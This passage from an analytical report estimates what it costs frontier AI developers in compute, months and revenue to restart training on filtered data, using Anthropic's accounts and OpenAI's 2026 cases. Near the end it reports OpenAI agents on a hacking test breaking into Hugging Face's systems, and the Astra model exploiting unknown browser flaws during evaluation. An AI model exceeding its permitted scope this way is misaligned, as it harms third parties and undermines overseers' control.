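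The contracts are a further reason to count this way. Anthropic must pay Google at least $114.5 billion through 2033, Amazon $110 billion through 2036 and Microsoft $44.9 billion, whether or not it uses the capacity, Hindustan Times reports. In September, Reuters reported that such fixed payments made up about 80 percent of a planned $518 billion, according to IBTimes UK's *Anthropic's IPO Filing Reveals AI Computing Commitments Through 2045*. A restart on chips under these contracts adds almost nothing to the company's payments. Its cost is the revenue or research that the chips would otherwise have produced, and adding the rent would count the same chips twice.

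The accounts allow a simple estimate of the lost revenue. In the second quarter of 2026, Anthropic earned $2.08 of revenue for every dollar it spent on compute, according to Tom's Hardware. At that rate, a restart using $0.6 billion of chip time would lose the company $1.25 billion of revenue. The third-quarter figures imply about $1.72 per dollar, which would make the loss $1.03 billion.

Both ratios are averages over all the company's compute, including the large part that serves no customers. A restart would use only some of the chips, and the value the company would lose by giving up just those chips could be much higher or lower than the average.

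Suppose all the chips came from serving paying customers. In the first half of the year, Anthropic spent $2.38 billion to serve customers who brought in $16.29 billion, or about $6.80 in revenue for each dollar spent. Taking $0.6 billion of compute away from them would then reduce revenue by $4.1 billion. Profit would fall by somewhat less, because Anthropic would pay less in fees to the cloud companies that resell Claude.

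But a sensible company would first cut back the uses that earn least, such as free access, which used at most $640 million of compute in six months. At that rate, suspending free access for three months would free about half the compute needed for a restart of that length. The company could free the rest by slowing responses or tightening limits for customers on fixed monthly subscriptions, who pay the same either way. It might lose future customers, but it would lose much less immediate revenue than the average suggests.

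Changes from one quarter to the next give another estimate of the marginal value of compute, though a poor one. Anthropic's revenue rose by about $3.15 for each additional dollar of compute between the first and second quarters, but by only $1.25 between the second and third. The extra compute did not cause all of either increase. The company links its rising revenue per dollar of compute to having bought capacity 12 to 18 months ahead. In the short run, therefore, revenue depended on demand, while compute spending depended on old contracts. In the third quarter the company also paid more for short-term chips, and price cuts and discounts reduced revenue by about $600 million, according to Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic’s growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter*.

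If the chips came from research instead, the company would lose no revenue at first, but it would start its next model later or run fewer experiments. The accounts don't show how much either would cost. Research and internal use take about two thirds of Anthropic's compute, so most of the chips would probably come from there.

The price of replacement chips gives a more useful limit. A developer that can hire extra capacity need not lose more than that capacity costs, because it could move some customers to the hired chips and run the restart on its own cluster. Assuming short-term compute costs twice as much as long-term compute, replacing $0.6 billion of chip time would cost $1.2 billion. Anthropic bought $5.0 billion of extra compute in the third quarter and made an operating loss partly as a result, which suggests that it valued the compute at no less than the short-term price.

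Capacity on that scale is sold in large blocks. According to a SpaceX filing quoted in Willison (2026), Anthropic agreed to pay $1.25 billion a month through May 2029 for capacity at the Colossus data centers, and either side could end the agreement on 90 days' notice. Three months would cost $3.75 billion, far more than the restart in this example needs, so the deal would make sense only if the company had other work for the remaining chips. Tom's Hardware reports that Anthropic has since expanded the deal to about $3.1 billion a month at full delivery, which suggests it has such work.

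A shortage of chips may not last. Anthropic warns investors that its margins could shrink as new hardware arrives before the revenue to support it. Amodei has said that a company would go bankrupt if it bought compute for tenfold yearly growth and grew only fivefold. In a milder case, the company would be paying for chips that no customers were using. Restarting training on those chips would cause a delay but add little expense beyond staff time.

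## How many months a restart takes

The delay depends on when the developer discovers that the model has dangerous knowledge. If tests reveal it at the end of pretraining, a restart delays the release only by the time it takes to prepare a filter and pretrain again, because the original model still had to go through post-training and testing. If the discovery comes just before release, the developer also has to repeat those two steps. The calendar here assumes the later discovery, which causes a longer delay.

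### Preparing the filter

No developer appears to have published how long it took to design and test a filter for a frontier model. Once a filter is built, 10,000 H100s could run it on 100 trillion tokens in about two days at the speed O'Brien and colleagues reached.

Deciding what to remove takes longer. Staff have to define the hazardous topics, label example documents, train a classifier, and read samples of what it keeps and discards. They then train small models on the filtered text and test them, perhaps several times. A model of the size O'Brien and colleagues used needs about 16,000 GPU-hours, so 1,000 GPUs could train one in 16 hours. The time specialists need to check each round probably matters more than the number of GPUs. A month seems a reasonable guess for a developer that has to build its filter, and two weeks for one that already has one from earlier research.

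The developer can start pretraining on the first batches of filtered text while the filter works through the rest. Starting before the small models have passed their tests would be risky, though, because a faulty filter would spoil the second run as well.

### Pretraining

Epoch AI has collected the training times of 38 frontier language models released since 2020, each among the five largest by compute at publication. Training times grew by a factor of about 1.4 a year, with a 90 percent range of 1.3 to 1.5. Longer training accounts for about a third of the growth in compute since 2018.

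Most training runs of known length lasted around three months. Leaked data suggest that GPT-4 trained for 90 to 100 days on about 25,000 Nvidia A100 chips, according to Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?*. Meta's Llama 3.1 405B took about two months on 16,000 GPUs, according to Longterm Wiki, and Epoch AI assumed 90 to 165 days for GPT-4.5. On the 1.4-fold trend, frontier runs would last more than seven months by the end of 2026, but no developer seems to have disclosed the length of such a recent run.

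A restart need not follow this trend, because it repeats a run of fixed size, probably with more chips than the developer had the first time. By the earlier estimate, repeating a run the size of Grok 4's takes just over 400 million GPU-hours, or about 84 days on 200,000 H100s. Epoch AI estimates that the largest known data center, SpaceXAI's Colossus 2 in Memphis, has the capacity of 1.5 million H100s. In principle, it could finish the same run in 11 days.

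In practice, developers need most of their chips for other work. Josh You, an analyst at Epoch AI, told Transformer that OpenAI had about 500,000 GPUs at the start of 2025. A training run of 10²⁷ FLOP, twice the size of Grok 4's, would have occupied around half of them for three months. The analyst called that "pretty irresponsible", because OpenAI needed the chips to serve users and run experiments.

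A company can divert chips from other work to a training run that is important enough. OpenAI decided to close its video app Sora partly to free computing capacity for its next model, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI CEO Sam Altman reportedly teases a "very strong" model internally*. But to finish a run in half the time, a company must divert twice as many chips, though for half as long.

There are also technical limits on how much adding chips can speed up a run. The chips have to exchange results after every step so that they all continue from the same weights. As a developer adds chips, each one does less computing between exchanges and spends more time waiting. Longterm Wiki calls this data movement a fundamental constraint on cluster size. Splitting the chips across several data centers adds to the delay because connections between sites are slower than those within one.

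Breakdowns also become more frequent as the cluster grows. Meta's staff could not keep their OPT training running for more than a day or two at a time on just 128 servers, according to the project's logbook, cited in *The longest training run* (Sevilla, Besiroglu and colleagues, 2022). Software for recovering from failures has improved since, but a run on a million chips has far more parts that can fail. A developer in a hurry might halve the 84 days by using twice as many chips, but is unlikely to get close to 11 days.

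### Post-training and testing

Developers rarely say how long post-training took. Outsiders can at best measure the whole time between the end of pretraining and release, which Epoch AI says is often weeks or months.

In the early years, the gap between training and release could exceed half a year. OpenAI began recruiting outside experts to test GPT-4 in August 2022, about seven months before launch, so a trained version probably existed by then. That date comes from *Pre-Deployment Safety Testing Timelines for Frontier AI Models*, a list that its author compiled with an AI model and spot-checked. Amodei told the Council on Foreign Relations that Anthropic delayed the first version of Claude by roughly six months because it was unsure of the model's safety properties. Neither company had released a similar model before, so both had more to learn about testing than a developer does today.

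Two releases from 2026 had shorter gaps. Meta finished pretraining a model codenamed Avocado by the end of December 2025 and released it as Muse Spark on 8 April, according to Understanding AI (2026). The gap was therefore at least 98 days. According to The Decoder's *Meta's internal memo signals AI comeback after rocky year*, an internal memo claimed that the base model could already compete with leading finished models in knowledge, visual perception and languages. But Meta missed a planned March release because the model lagged behind competitors in reasoning, coding and writing. Those abilities depend heavily on post-training, which probably took up much of the gap.

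OpenAI seems to have moved faster with GPT-5.5, codenamed Spud. Altman reportedly told staff on 24 March 2026 that pretraining had finished, and the model came out 30 days later. The actual time between pretraining and release was probably longer. The original report, Palazzolo and Efrati's *OpenAI CEO Shifts Responsibilities, Preps 'Spud' AI Model*, says only that the company had completed "initial development". SecureBio, a biosecurity organization, was already testing pre-release versions on 2 April, and Axios' *OpenAI releases "Spud" GPT-5.5 model* (2026) reports that some Nvidia employees used the model for several weeks before its release. A usable version therefore existed within days of Altman's message, or before it. Thirty days is best treated as the shortest plausible time for post-training and testing.

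Even a developer that reuses its post-training tasks and examples has to repeat the computation. In the earlier example, reinforcement learning for a model like Grok 4 needed 140 million GPU-hours, or 29 days on 200,000 H100s.

Extra chips shorten this stage less than they shorten pretraining, because the model can attempt each batch of tasks only after training on the previous one. If each batch takes two hours because some tasks are long, and training needs 500 updates, the stage lasts 1,000 hours, or about six weeks, no matter how many chips the developer adds. Developers can shorten it by starting new attempts before the old ones finish, but the model then learns partly from attempts by an outdated version of itself. If pretraining took only a few weeks, post-training and testing could account for most of the delay.

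Outside testers have had from a few days to a few weeks with a model. The UK's AI Security Institute had three working days with Claude Opus 4.6. METR, a nonprofit that measures what AI systems can do, received a version of GPT-5 four weeks before release. Under the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI, at least 20 business days is appropriate for most serious risks.

Much of this testing can overlap with post-training, because testers often work on an unfinished version of the model. Tests of the filter can start earlier, during pretraining. If a copy of the weights saved halfway through can answer detailed questions about the banned topics, the developer can stop the run before wasting the other half.

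Some testing can't start until the model is finished, and a filtered model needs more of this testing than usual. The developer wants to know that the model lacks the filtered knowledge, as well as that it declines to share it, so testers have to try to restore that knowledge through further training. Testers who have access to the model only briefly may be unable to do such work. Apollo Research, which tests models for deception, gave no formal assessment of Claude Opus 4.6 because it expected the necessary experiments to take too long to develop.

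### How much time a later start recovers

The developer does not lose all of the delay, because training methods improve in the meantime. Sevilla and colleagues studied this effect to find out how long a training run can usefully last. They imagine a developer that wants the best possible model by a fixed deadline and has to choose when to start. An early start leaves more time for training, while a late one allows better chips and algorithms. If T is the deadline, S the start and g the yearly rate at which chips and algorithms improve, the effective compute by the deadline is proportional to

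e^(gS) × (T − S)

This is largest when T − S = 1/g. If a run is longer than 1/g, starting it a day later gains more from better methods than it loses from one less day of training.

In its update of this calculation, Epoch AI assumes that better algorithms cut the compute needed for a given result threefold a year, and that a dollar buys 1.35 times as much hardware performance each year. The combined rate is ln 3 + ln 1.35, or about 1.40, so the longest worthwhile run lasts 1 ÷ 1.40 years, or 8.6 months, with a 90 percent range of 6.1 to 14.2 months. Epoch AI expects actual runs to reach this limit around May 2027, though the date could fall between August 2025 and September 2029. With the more recent hardware estimate of 1.49-fold a year, the limit falls to 8.0 months.

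Suppose one developer starts a 12-month run today, while another with the same budget waits four months and trains for eight. The second developer's chips and algorithms are together about 1.6 times as good, so it finishes on the same day with 6 percent more effective compute.

In a run of ordinary length, however, a late start reduces effective compute. If a developer with a deadline three months away waits one month, better methods make its training 12 percent more efficient, but it loses a third of its training time and ends up with 25 percent less effective compute. Better methods therefore make up for only part of the delay from a restart.

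How much time the developer recovers through better algorithms depends on when the original run began. If pretraining took three months, post-training and testing took two, and preparing the filter took one, the restart begins six months after the original run did. If algorithms become three times as efficient each year, they are 1.7 times as efficient by then. The developer could match the original model in about 48 days of pretraining instead of 84, saving a little over a month, or train for the full 84 days and get a better model.

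This calculation leaves out better hardware, because the developer would probably use the same chips. Epoch AI found that developers were still training frontier models on recent chip designs a median of 3.9 years after the chips came out.

Other estimates of algorithmic progress give similar savings. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* (2026) lists several, including an Epoch AI estimate that the compute needed for a given result halves every eight months, which would shorten the 84 days to about 50. It also lists a guess by Amodei that the compute needed falls to a quarter each year, which would shorten the 84 days to about 42.

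All of these estimates probably overstate the savings for a restart. They describe progress across the industry, some of which the original run may already have used. New methods also need testing before a developer uses them in a run costing hundreds of millions of dollars, and a developer that wants to finish quickly might prefer methods it knows work.

When Anthropic postponed a pretraining run, it continued its smaller-scale research, which Amodei expected to make up "some (but far from all)" of the lost time (Rojas, 2026, *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January*). He apparently gave no figure. A restart might recover less of the lost time than a postponement of the same length, because the second run would take chips away from research.

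### Objections to the longest-run calculation

The calculation has several weaknesses. One is that developers can often move a deadline if a few more weeks of training would noticeably improve the model. Sevilla and colleagues reply that many companies start runs at different times, so the largest model in any quarter will come from the company whose run was closest to the best length. This answers the objection only if the largest model is also the most impressive, which it often has not been.

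The treatment of hardware is also doubtful. New chips arrive only every year or two, so waiting a month usually brings no improvement. Older chips stay in use for a long time, which suggests that developers do not time their runs to get the newest ones. Developers also keep using chips after a run ends, but the calculation counts only what the chips contribute to that run. Without hardware progress, the longest worthwhile run would be 10.9 months instead of 8.6. Sevilla and colleagues say that their calculation does not apply to a developer that rents a small share of the available chips, since that developer could wait and then rent many more chips for a short run.

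One reader of the LessWrong copy of *The longest training run* objected that developers can save a run partway through and resume it with better methods, so a long run need not fall as far behind as the calculation implies. This is a good objection for ordinary training, but resuming a saved run does not help a developer that wants to remove knowledge, because the saved weights already contain it.

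The 8.6-month figure is best treated as a rough upper limit. Longterm Wiki reports that runs rarely exceed six months, but this is only weak evidence for the limit because developers have other reasons to keep runs short. For a restart, the rate of algorithmic progress matters much more than the limit.

### Waiting for the next planned model

If the developer saves the filter for its next planned model instead of restarting, the filtered model arrives later by the time between the filter being ready and the planned start of the next run. This assumes that the next run takes as long as the restart would.

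Suppose filtering takes one month, pretraining three, and post-training and testing two. An immediate restart would produce a filtered model after six months. If the next planned run starts in two months, its model will be ready after seven. Waiting for that run would delay the filtered model by one month but should produce a stronger one.

An immediate restart looks worse if both runs need the same chips. It would occupy them until the end of the fourth month, so the next model would be ready after nine months instead of seven. In return, the developer would get a filtered model one month sooner than by waiting. An immediate restart would look much better if the next planned run were a year away, because waiting would then mean no filtered model for 17 months.

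A company can release new versions often and still go a long time between new base models. GPT-5.5 came out six weeks after GPT-5.4 (Goldman, 2026, *OpenAI releases GPT-5.5 amid a shift to rapid-fire AI updates*). But *The AI Landscape* (Jordamøn, 2026) describes it as OpenAI's first new base model since GPT-4.5, which had come out about 14 months earlier. The versions in between added post-training to an existing base model. A company can't filter the pretraining data for such an update, because the update involves no new pretraining.

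New dangers may also be most likely to appear in a new base model, since it often brings a large jump in ability. A company that rarely replaces its base model could then discover a danger when the next replacement is furthest away.

Companies can plan their runs closer together than that. Anthropic released Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 on 9 November 2026, the month it had planned to start pretraining their successor. If it had found a reason at release to filter the data, waiting for the postponed run in January would probably have been better than restarting. Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker* points out that outsiders cannot verify those dates. It also notes that Anthropic's prospectus had already mentioned a delay of "more than a month", and that a false statement there would carry legal risk.

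### Low, middle and high estimates

The estimates below cover the time from the decision to restart until the retrained model is ready for release. They exclude any time a developer deliberately holds back a finished model, as Anthropic did with Mythos for four months in 2026.

| Step | Low | Middle | High |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prepare and test the filter | 0.5 months | 1 month | 2 months |
| Pretrain | 1.5 months | 3 months | 5.5 months |
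| Post-train, with overlapping tests | 1 month | 2 months | 3.5 months |
| Further testing of the finished model | none | none | 1 month |
| **Total** | **3 months** | **6 months** | **12 months** |

The low estimate assumes good luck at every step. The filter must be nearly ready, and the developer must have either twice as many chips as before or algorithms that have improved enough to halve pretraining time. Post-training and testing must also take no longer than the 30 days reported for GPT-5.5.

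The middle estimate allows the typical three months for pretraining and two months for post-training and testing, which is between the gaps for GPT-5.5 and Muse Spark. Meta's new team built Muse Spark in nine months, according to Axios' *Meta debuts Muse Spark, first AI model under Alexandr Wang* (2026). Those nine months included design work that a restart would not repeat, so six months seems plausible.

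In the high estimate, pretraining takes 165 days, the top of Epoch AI's range for GPT-4.5, and post-training takes slightly longer than Muse Spark's whole gap. Outside testers then get the 20 business days in the European code. If post-training and testing together took seven months, as they did for GPT-4, the total would rise to 14.5 months.

The filter times in all three cases are assumptions not based on any published schedule. If the developer discovers the danger at the end of pretraining instead of just before release, only the first two steps add to the delay, which falls to 2, 4 or 7.5 months.

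## What a delay costs in the market

A developer that releases a model late loses revenue from customers who would have paid for it on time but instead spend their money elsewhere or not at all. The loss depends on how far competitors advance during the delay and how easily customers can switch. The main example here is a four-month delay, the middle estimate for a developer that discovers the danger at the end of pretraining.

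### How far the frontier moves in four months

The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) combines more than fifty benchmarks into one score per model, on a scale where GPT-5 scores 150. Since September 2024, when OpenAI released the first reasoning models (models that work through a problem at length before answering), the highest score has risen by 14 points a year. Epoch AI puts the rate for non-reasoning models at 6 points a year.

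At 14 points a year, four months amount to about 4.7 points. For example, OpenAI released GPT-5, which scored 150, in August 2025 and GPT-5.2 Pro, which scored 154.7, in December. A developer that had a model as good as GPT-5 ready in August but delayed its release until December would have had to sell it against GPT-5.2 Pro.

Customers might not notice a gap of that size. Epoch AI gives GPT-5.5 a score of 158.6, with a confidence interval from 156.4 to 165.9, which is wider than four months of progress. A model 4.7 points behind could still suit a particular customer's work better, or be cheap enough to make up the difference.

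A delay can also make a developer miss its turn in first place. GPT-4 had the highest score for about a year after its release in March 2023. Since Claude 3 Opus overtook it in February 2024, the lead has changed 17 times, with a median stay at the top of about seven weeks, according to The Decoder's *GPT-4's dominance lasted a year*. That count runs to about the end of June 2026, since Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) announced the underlying analysis on 8 July. At that pace, a four-month delay is long enough for two or three changes of lead.

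These changes of lead are between models, though, and the new leader often comes from the same company as the old one. In Epoch AI's mid-2026 scores, four OpenAI models (GPT-5.2 Pro, GPT-5.3 Codex, GPT-5.4 Pro and GPT-5.5 Pro) appear to have held the record one after another from December 2025. Small revisions to the scores can also add or remove a change of lead. Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro was ahead of GPT-5.3 Codex in the scores Epoch AI used in May, but behind it in the later scores.

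Globaia, which charts AI progress using Epoch AI's data, counts 12 times since GPT-4 that the lead has passed from one company to another. If that count runs to November 2026, the lead has changed companies about once every 12 weeks since GPT-4 lost it.

| Delay | Rise in the highest score | Changes of leading model | Changes of leading company |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 months | 3.5 points | 1.9 | 1.1 |
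| 4 months | 4.7 points | 2.5 | 1.5 |
| 6 months | 7 points | 3.7 | 2.2 |
| 12 months | 14 points | 7.4 | 4.4 |

The effect on a developer depends on how far ahead its model would have been if released on time. GPT-5.5 Pro beat the previous record by 3.4 points, or about three months of progress at the average rate. After a four-month delay, a model like that would be about 1.3 points below the trend instead of setting a record. But competitors do not improve at a steady rate. Claude Fable 5 came out seven weeks after GPT-5.5 Pro and scored 161.0, compared with 161.3 for GPT-5.5 Pro, so OpenAI could apparently have released its model two months late and still had the highest score.

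### The gap to open-weight models

A late model also has to compete with open-weight models, whose weights anyone can download and run. These are often much cheaper to use than closed models, so if a delay erases a closed model's advantage over them, its developer will find it hard to charge a premium.

Epoch AI estimated that the best open-weight models were on average four months behind the best closed ones between January and late May 2026. For each day in that period, it took the highest-scoring open-weight model and looked for the most recent record-holder that was not significantly better. To allow for uncertainty, it recalculated the scores many times from random resamples of the benchmark results. It counted an open-weight model as having caught up if it beat the record-holder in at least 5 percent of those recalculations.

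That test is lenient. When Epoch AI required the open-weight model to score higher outright, the lag grew to six months. The average gap was 8 points, with a 90 percent range of 7 to 11, and the frontier takes about seven months to rise by 8 points. Six or seven months is therefore probably a better estimate of how long a closed model stays ahead.

The true lag could be even longer. Epoch AI notes that open-weight models tend to do worse on private benchmarks, perhaps because their developers tune them more heavily for public ones, and that closed developers do not always release their best models. The LessWrong post *How far behind are open models* compares the two kinds of benchmark and concludes that the public ones understate the gap by almost a factor of two, though it acknowledges that its data are limited. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* puts the lag at six to seven months as of October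 2026 in hacking ability, one of the fields where a developer might want to filter.

If open-weight models trail the frontier by six or seven months, a frontier model released four months late would still be two or three months ahead of them. One released six months late would have almost no lead.

However, a model can take customers from frontier developers without matching their best models. Cloutier, Kan and colleagues (2026) argue in *Are Open Models Catching Up?* that the open-weight models GLM 5.3 and Kimi K3 can do many of the coding tasks behind Anthropic's growth. Mint's *Anthropic says it is profitable* reports that some developers have switched to open models to cut costs. A closed developer may already have lost its advantage with those customers, whether or not its next model is late.

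### From months to revenue

Anthropic's accounts show how much a delay puts at risk. The company first told investors that its revenue had risen 45 percent, from $11.6 billion in the second quarter of 2026 to $16.8 billion in the third. Its amended prospectus raised the third-quarter figure to $16.96 billion, according to Financial Express, which makes the growth 47 percent.

Suppose that Anthropic would have grown by 45 percent again in the fourth quarter, but a late model cut this to 20 percent. Revenue that quarter would be $20.4 billion instead of $24.6 billion, a loss of $4.2 billion. The 20 percent figure is illustrative. The table shows the loss at different growth rates, and for a slowdown that lasts two quarters. A four-month delay falls between the two columns.

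| Growth per quarter on time | Growth per quarter when late | Revenue lost in one quarter | Revenue lost over two quarters |
|---|---|---|---|
| 45% | 35% | $1.7 billion | $6.4 billion |
| 35% | 20% | $2.5 billion | $9.0 billion |
| 45% | 20% | $4.2 billion | $15.5 billion |
| 45% | 0% | $7.6 billion | $26.3 billion |

Doubling the length of the slowdown more than triples the loss, because the second quarter starts from a lower base and also grows more slowly. For the same reason, a fast-growing company loses more from a given delay than one with flat sales. The two-quarter figures are less reliable because they assume that Anthropic could otherwise have kept up its growth for another half year.

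Growth of 45 percent may be too optimistic even for one quarter. Business Standard's *Anthropic's revenue rises 45% to $16.8 billion in Q3 ahead of IPO* reports that the research firm SemiAnalysis estimated Anthropic's annualized revenue at about $74 billion after the third quarter. It also reports that a person at the company's investor meeting said the company expected $110 billion by the end of the year. If revenue grew steadily between those two figures, Anthropic would bring in about $23 billion in the fourth quarter, roughly 35 percent more than in the third. If growth fell to 20 percent instead, it would lose $2.5 billion in revenue that quarter.

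### Comparing the loss with the compute bill

Repeating a final training run in 2026 would cost about $0.6 billion in chip time, according to the estimates from hardware and company accounts. A revenue loss of $4.2 billion is seven times that amount, and more than 40% of the nearly $10 billion Anthropic spent on all its compute and infrastructure in the third quarter.

The lost profit is smaller than the lost revenue, however, because a company that sells less also spends less. In the first half of 2026, the compute for serving paying customers cost Anthropic about 15 cents per dollar of revenue. Fees to partners, mainly the cloud companies that resell Claude, rose by $2.7 billion from a year earlier, Hindustan Times reports, so they were at least 17 cents per dollar. Subtracting both costs leaves a lost profit of about $2.9 billion, or about $3.5 billion if Anthropic has to pay for the compute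 anyway under its long contracts. That is still five or six times the cost of the chips.

That ratio depends on the assumed fall in growth, but the delay would still be the larger cost if growth fell much less. If each dollar of lost revenue reduces profit by 69 cents, a fall of about five percentage points in Anthropic's quarterly growth, say from 45 to 40 percent, would reduce its profit by $0.6 billion.

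Adding the two costs would count some of the chips twice. Serving $4.2 billion worth of customers takes about $0.6 billion of compute at the first-half rate, almost exactly what the restart needs. If those customers left, Anthropic could run the restart on the chips they had been using, without turning other customers away.

The loss in company value could be much larger than the loss in one quarter's sales, because investors pay for future growth. A company about to sell shares has more reason than usual to avoid a weak quarter. The estimate of Anthropic's value in prediction markets fell by about 4 percent on the third-quarter news, according to thezvi, who adds that traders already knew its models had gone through a difficult period. Press reports expected a valuation of $1.5 trillion to $2 trillion at listing, so a 4 percent drop would be $60 billion to $80 billion. That figure is shaky,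 because such markets can be thinly traded and the same news contained information about costs. But even a tenth of it would be ten times the compute bill.

### Did weaker models slow Anthropic's growth?

Anthropic's third quarter is the closest thing to a real test of these assumptions. Its growth fell from 144 percent in the second quarter to 47 percent in the third, and thezvi attributes part of the slowdown to models that people disliked. If that is right, falling behind for a few months can greatly slow a developer's growth.

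Thezvi offers other explanations for the slowdown. Customers were concerned about how long Anthropic keeps data from Fable, OpenAI's Astra was impressive, and some people claim that usage is seasonally low in the third quarter. Astra came out in September, so it could have affected only the last month of the quarter and can explain little of the slowdown.

According to Business Standard, the *Financial Times* points to competition from OpenAI and cheaper Chinese models, and to two large customers, Meta and Microsoft, using their own AI tools more. Anthropic also cut back its sales for distillation, in which other developers train their models on Claude's answers. These sales had brought in 5 to 7 percent of its revenue.

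In dollars, some of these effects are large enough to explain the slowdown. Revenue rose by about $6.8 billion between the first and second quarters and by $5.4 billion between the second and third, which is $1.4 billion less. Price cuts and discounts reduced revenue by about $0.6 billion. Ending distillation sales completely would have removed another $0.6 billion to $0.8 billion, if they made up the same share of second-quarter revenue. Together these would account for $1.2 billion to $1.4 billion of the slowdown, leaving little to attribute to weaker models.

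This calculation assumes that sales normally rise by about the same dollar amount each quarter. If the benchmark is instead continued growth of 144 percent a quarter, Anthropic fell more than $11 billion short, and price cuts and distillation would explain only a small part of that. But no company of its size could more than double its sales every quarter for long. Price cuts are also not a fully separate explanation, since a developer with a clearly better model has less need to cut prices. Nolan suggests that the cuts may have been a response to cheaper competitors.

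Anthropic's revenue grew by almost half in the third quarter, while some observers considered its models worse than the competition, so the fall to 20 percent in the illustration looks pessimistic. Weaker models may still have slowed the company's growth, but the quarter's results don't show that they did.

### How easily customers can leave

Many of Anthropic's customers pay for what they use, so they can send their next request to another company's model without breaking a contract. In the first half of 2026, 48 percent of Anthropic's revenue came through the cloud marketplaces of Amazon, Google and Microsoft, where a business that buys Claude can often choose a competing model through the same account. The cloud companies also sell their own models, and Anthropic warns investors that they could favor those, Hindustan Times reports.

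The five largest customers bring in about 25% of revenue, so losing one of average size among them would reduce revenue by roughly $0.85 billion per quarter at third-quarter sales. The largest buyers can also be the most able to build a replacement, as Meta and Microsoft show, although a delayed Claude model would be only one of their reasons to do so.

Other figures suggest that customers stay. Anthropic reported net revenue retention of about 900 percent at the end of September, meaning that customers from a year earlier were spending about nine times as much. Over half of the customers worth at least $100,000 a year used both its developer platform and one of its applications, up from around 30 percent at the end of 2025. A company that has built Claude into its software and trained its staff to use the applications needs more work to leave.

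Neither figure measures switching directly, though. Net revenue retention combines customers who left with customers who grew, so a few that grew very quickly can offset many departures. If customers that made up half of last year's spending had left, the rest would need to have spent eighteen times as much as before to produce the same 900 percent. A customer that uses two Anthropic products may also use another company's. A business might write software with Claude and keep a second provider for everything else, then gradually move work to whichever model does it better.

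That kind of gradual shift is probably the main risk from a delay of a few months. A customer that already uses two providers can shift toward the other one without cancelling anything, and the late developer would see only slower growth.

### Why the loss may be smaller

A developer that restarts training can still sell its existing models. All of Anthropic's $16.96 billion in third-quarter revenue came from models that were already finished. The delay puts at risk only the additional sales a newer model would have brought.

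Those additional sales may not last long. The median leading model stays at the top for seven weeks, so a model that took the lead on its original schedule would usually have lost it well before a four-month delay ended. The developer misses perhaps two months as the market leader, then spends the rest of the delay a little further behind than it would otherwise have been.

A shortage of chips also limits how much revenue a developer loses from a delay. If Anthropic still has more demand than it can serve during a restart, a customer who leaves makes room for another who was waiting, and total revenue barely changes. The new customer might pay less or need more support, but the loss would be far below $4.2 billion. This would no longer hold if new data centers gave the company more capacity than its customers wanted.

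A developer can also win customers back. Thezvi expects an impressive fourth quarter because of Claude Opus 5.5, which he considers clearly the best model available. The company's reported target of $110 billion in annualized revenue by the end of the year implies it expects a recovery too. Both are forecasts, and the second comes from a company trying to sell shares. A retrained model might increase sales less than Opus 5.5, because it would reach customers several months after the date it was designed for.

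If its policy allows general sale with safeguards, as Anthropic's does at CB-1, the developer could sell the original model that way during the restart and replace it when the filtered model was ready. It would lose the sales that its classifiers prevented and any customers who disliked changing models twice, but not a whole quarter's growth. The full cost of delay applies when the developer considers no available safeguard strong enough.

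For a company of Anthropic's size in late 2026, the plausible cost of a four-month delay varies widely. If the original model stays on sale, or if new customers from unmet demand replace those who leave, the lost profit could be below $0.5 billion, which is less than the compute bill. If the developer withholds the model and its quarterly revenue growth falls by 10 to 25 percentage points for one quarter, it loses $1.7 billion to $4.2 billion in revenue, or about $1.2 billion to $3.5 billion in profit. If the slowdown lasts two quarters, as it might with a six-month delay, the lost revenue could exceed $10 billion.

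Even the largest of these losses would not threaten Anthropic's survival soon, since it had $146.6 billion in cash, short-term investments and available credit at the end of September. But it has committed to about $895 billion of spending, mostly on compute, and much of that will fall due whether or not its revenue keeps up. A smaller developer with similar commitments for its size and less cash would be much less able to withstand the losses from a late model.

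## What developers did when a model had to be redone, dropped or repaired

In the second half of 2026, OpenAI delayed one model because of its hacking ability, paused frontier training twice and dropped another model shortly before its planned release. It reported no restart of pretraining in any of these cases. All of them come from OpenAI, which also supplied most of the details, so they are better evidence of what it chose than of what other developers would do.

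### Astra and the Critical threshold

Of these cases, only Astra's delay began with a hazard threshold. On 7 August, OpenAI announced that it could not rule out Critical hacking ability in the model and decided to slow its development until the right safeguards were in place, according to Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026). Axios' *OpenAI's Astra model delay spotlights AI scaling risks* (2026) described this as possibly the first public example of a frontier developer slowing a model specifically because of cyber concerns. It added that OpenAI would eventually release Astra, so the company had apparently already decided to sell the model and was still deciding when and how.

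Further tests in August strengthened the evidence. Astra scored 100 percent on ExploitBench, which measures whether a model can write working attacks for known software flaws. OpenAI worried that some of those flaws had appeared in Astra's training text, so it built a second test from 20 serious flaws disclosed more recently in V8, the part of the Chrome browser that runs JavaScript. Astra again did much better than GPT-5.6 Sol, an earlier OpenAI model, and during the test it found and used two previously unknown flaws.

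That result is a reason to doubt that a restart on filtered data would have solved the problem. A filter can remove reports of known flaws, but the two flaws Astra found had never been reported. A broader filter that also removed textbooks and articles on how attacks work might have made Astra worse at finding new flaws, but it would probably also have made the model worse at writing secure software and helping defenders. OpenAI's test cannot show how much of Astra's skill came from such text and how much came from practice in reinforcement learning.

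OpenAI instead repaired Astra after training it. The company trained Astra to refuse harmful cyber requests more reliably, strengthened the classifiers around it, and at first limited advanced security work to a small group of testers. When OpenAI tested the models with requests designed to trick them into giving forbidden help, Astra refused 91.5 percent and GPT-5.6 Sol refused 59 percent. Because Astra still didn't refuse every request, OpenAI also relied on the classifiers. The company warned that these safeguards would sometimes interrupt legitimate work, including tasks with no obvious connection to cybersecurity.

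Astra went on sale on 3 September, 27 days after the first warning on 7 August. Nobody outside the company knows how much of that was delay, because OpenAI had not announced a release date and would have spent some of the time on testing anyway. An earlier two-week pause had also stopped part of Astra's training. If that pause ended before the first warning, the two periods add up to 41 days, less than half the low estimate of three months for a restart.

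### Two pauses in training

The earlier pause followed a security failure in July 2026, when OpenAI agents taking a hacking test broke into the systems of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets. Astra was not one of the models involved. According to OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (18 August 2026), the company then stopped its frontier models from running code or using internet tools in its research clusters, and reviewed the affected work item by item to decide what could safely continue. It also paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on the latest models it intended to release.

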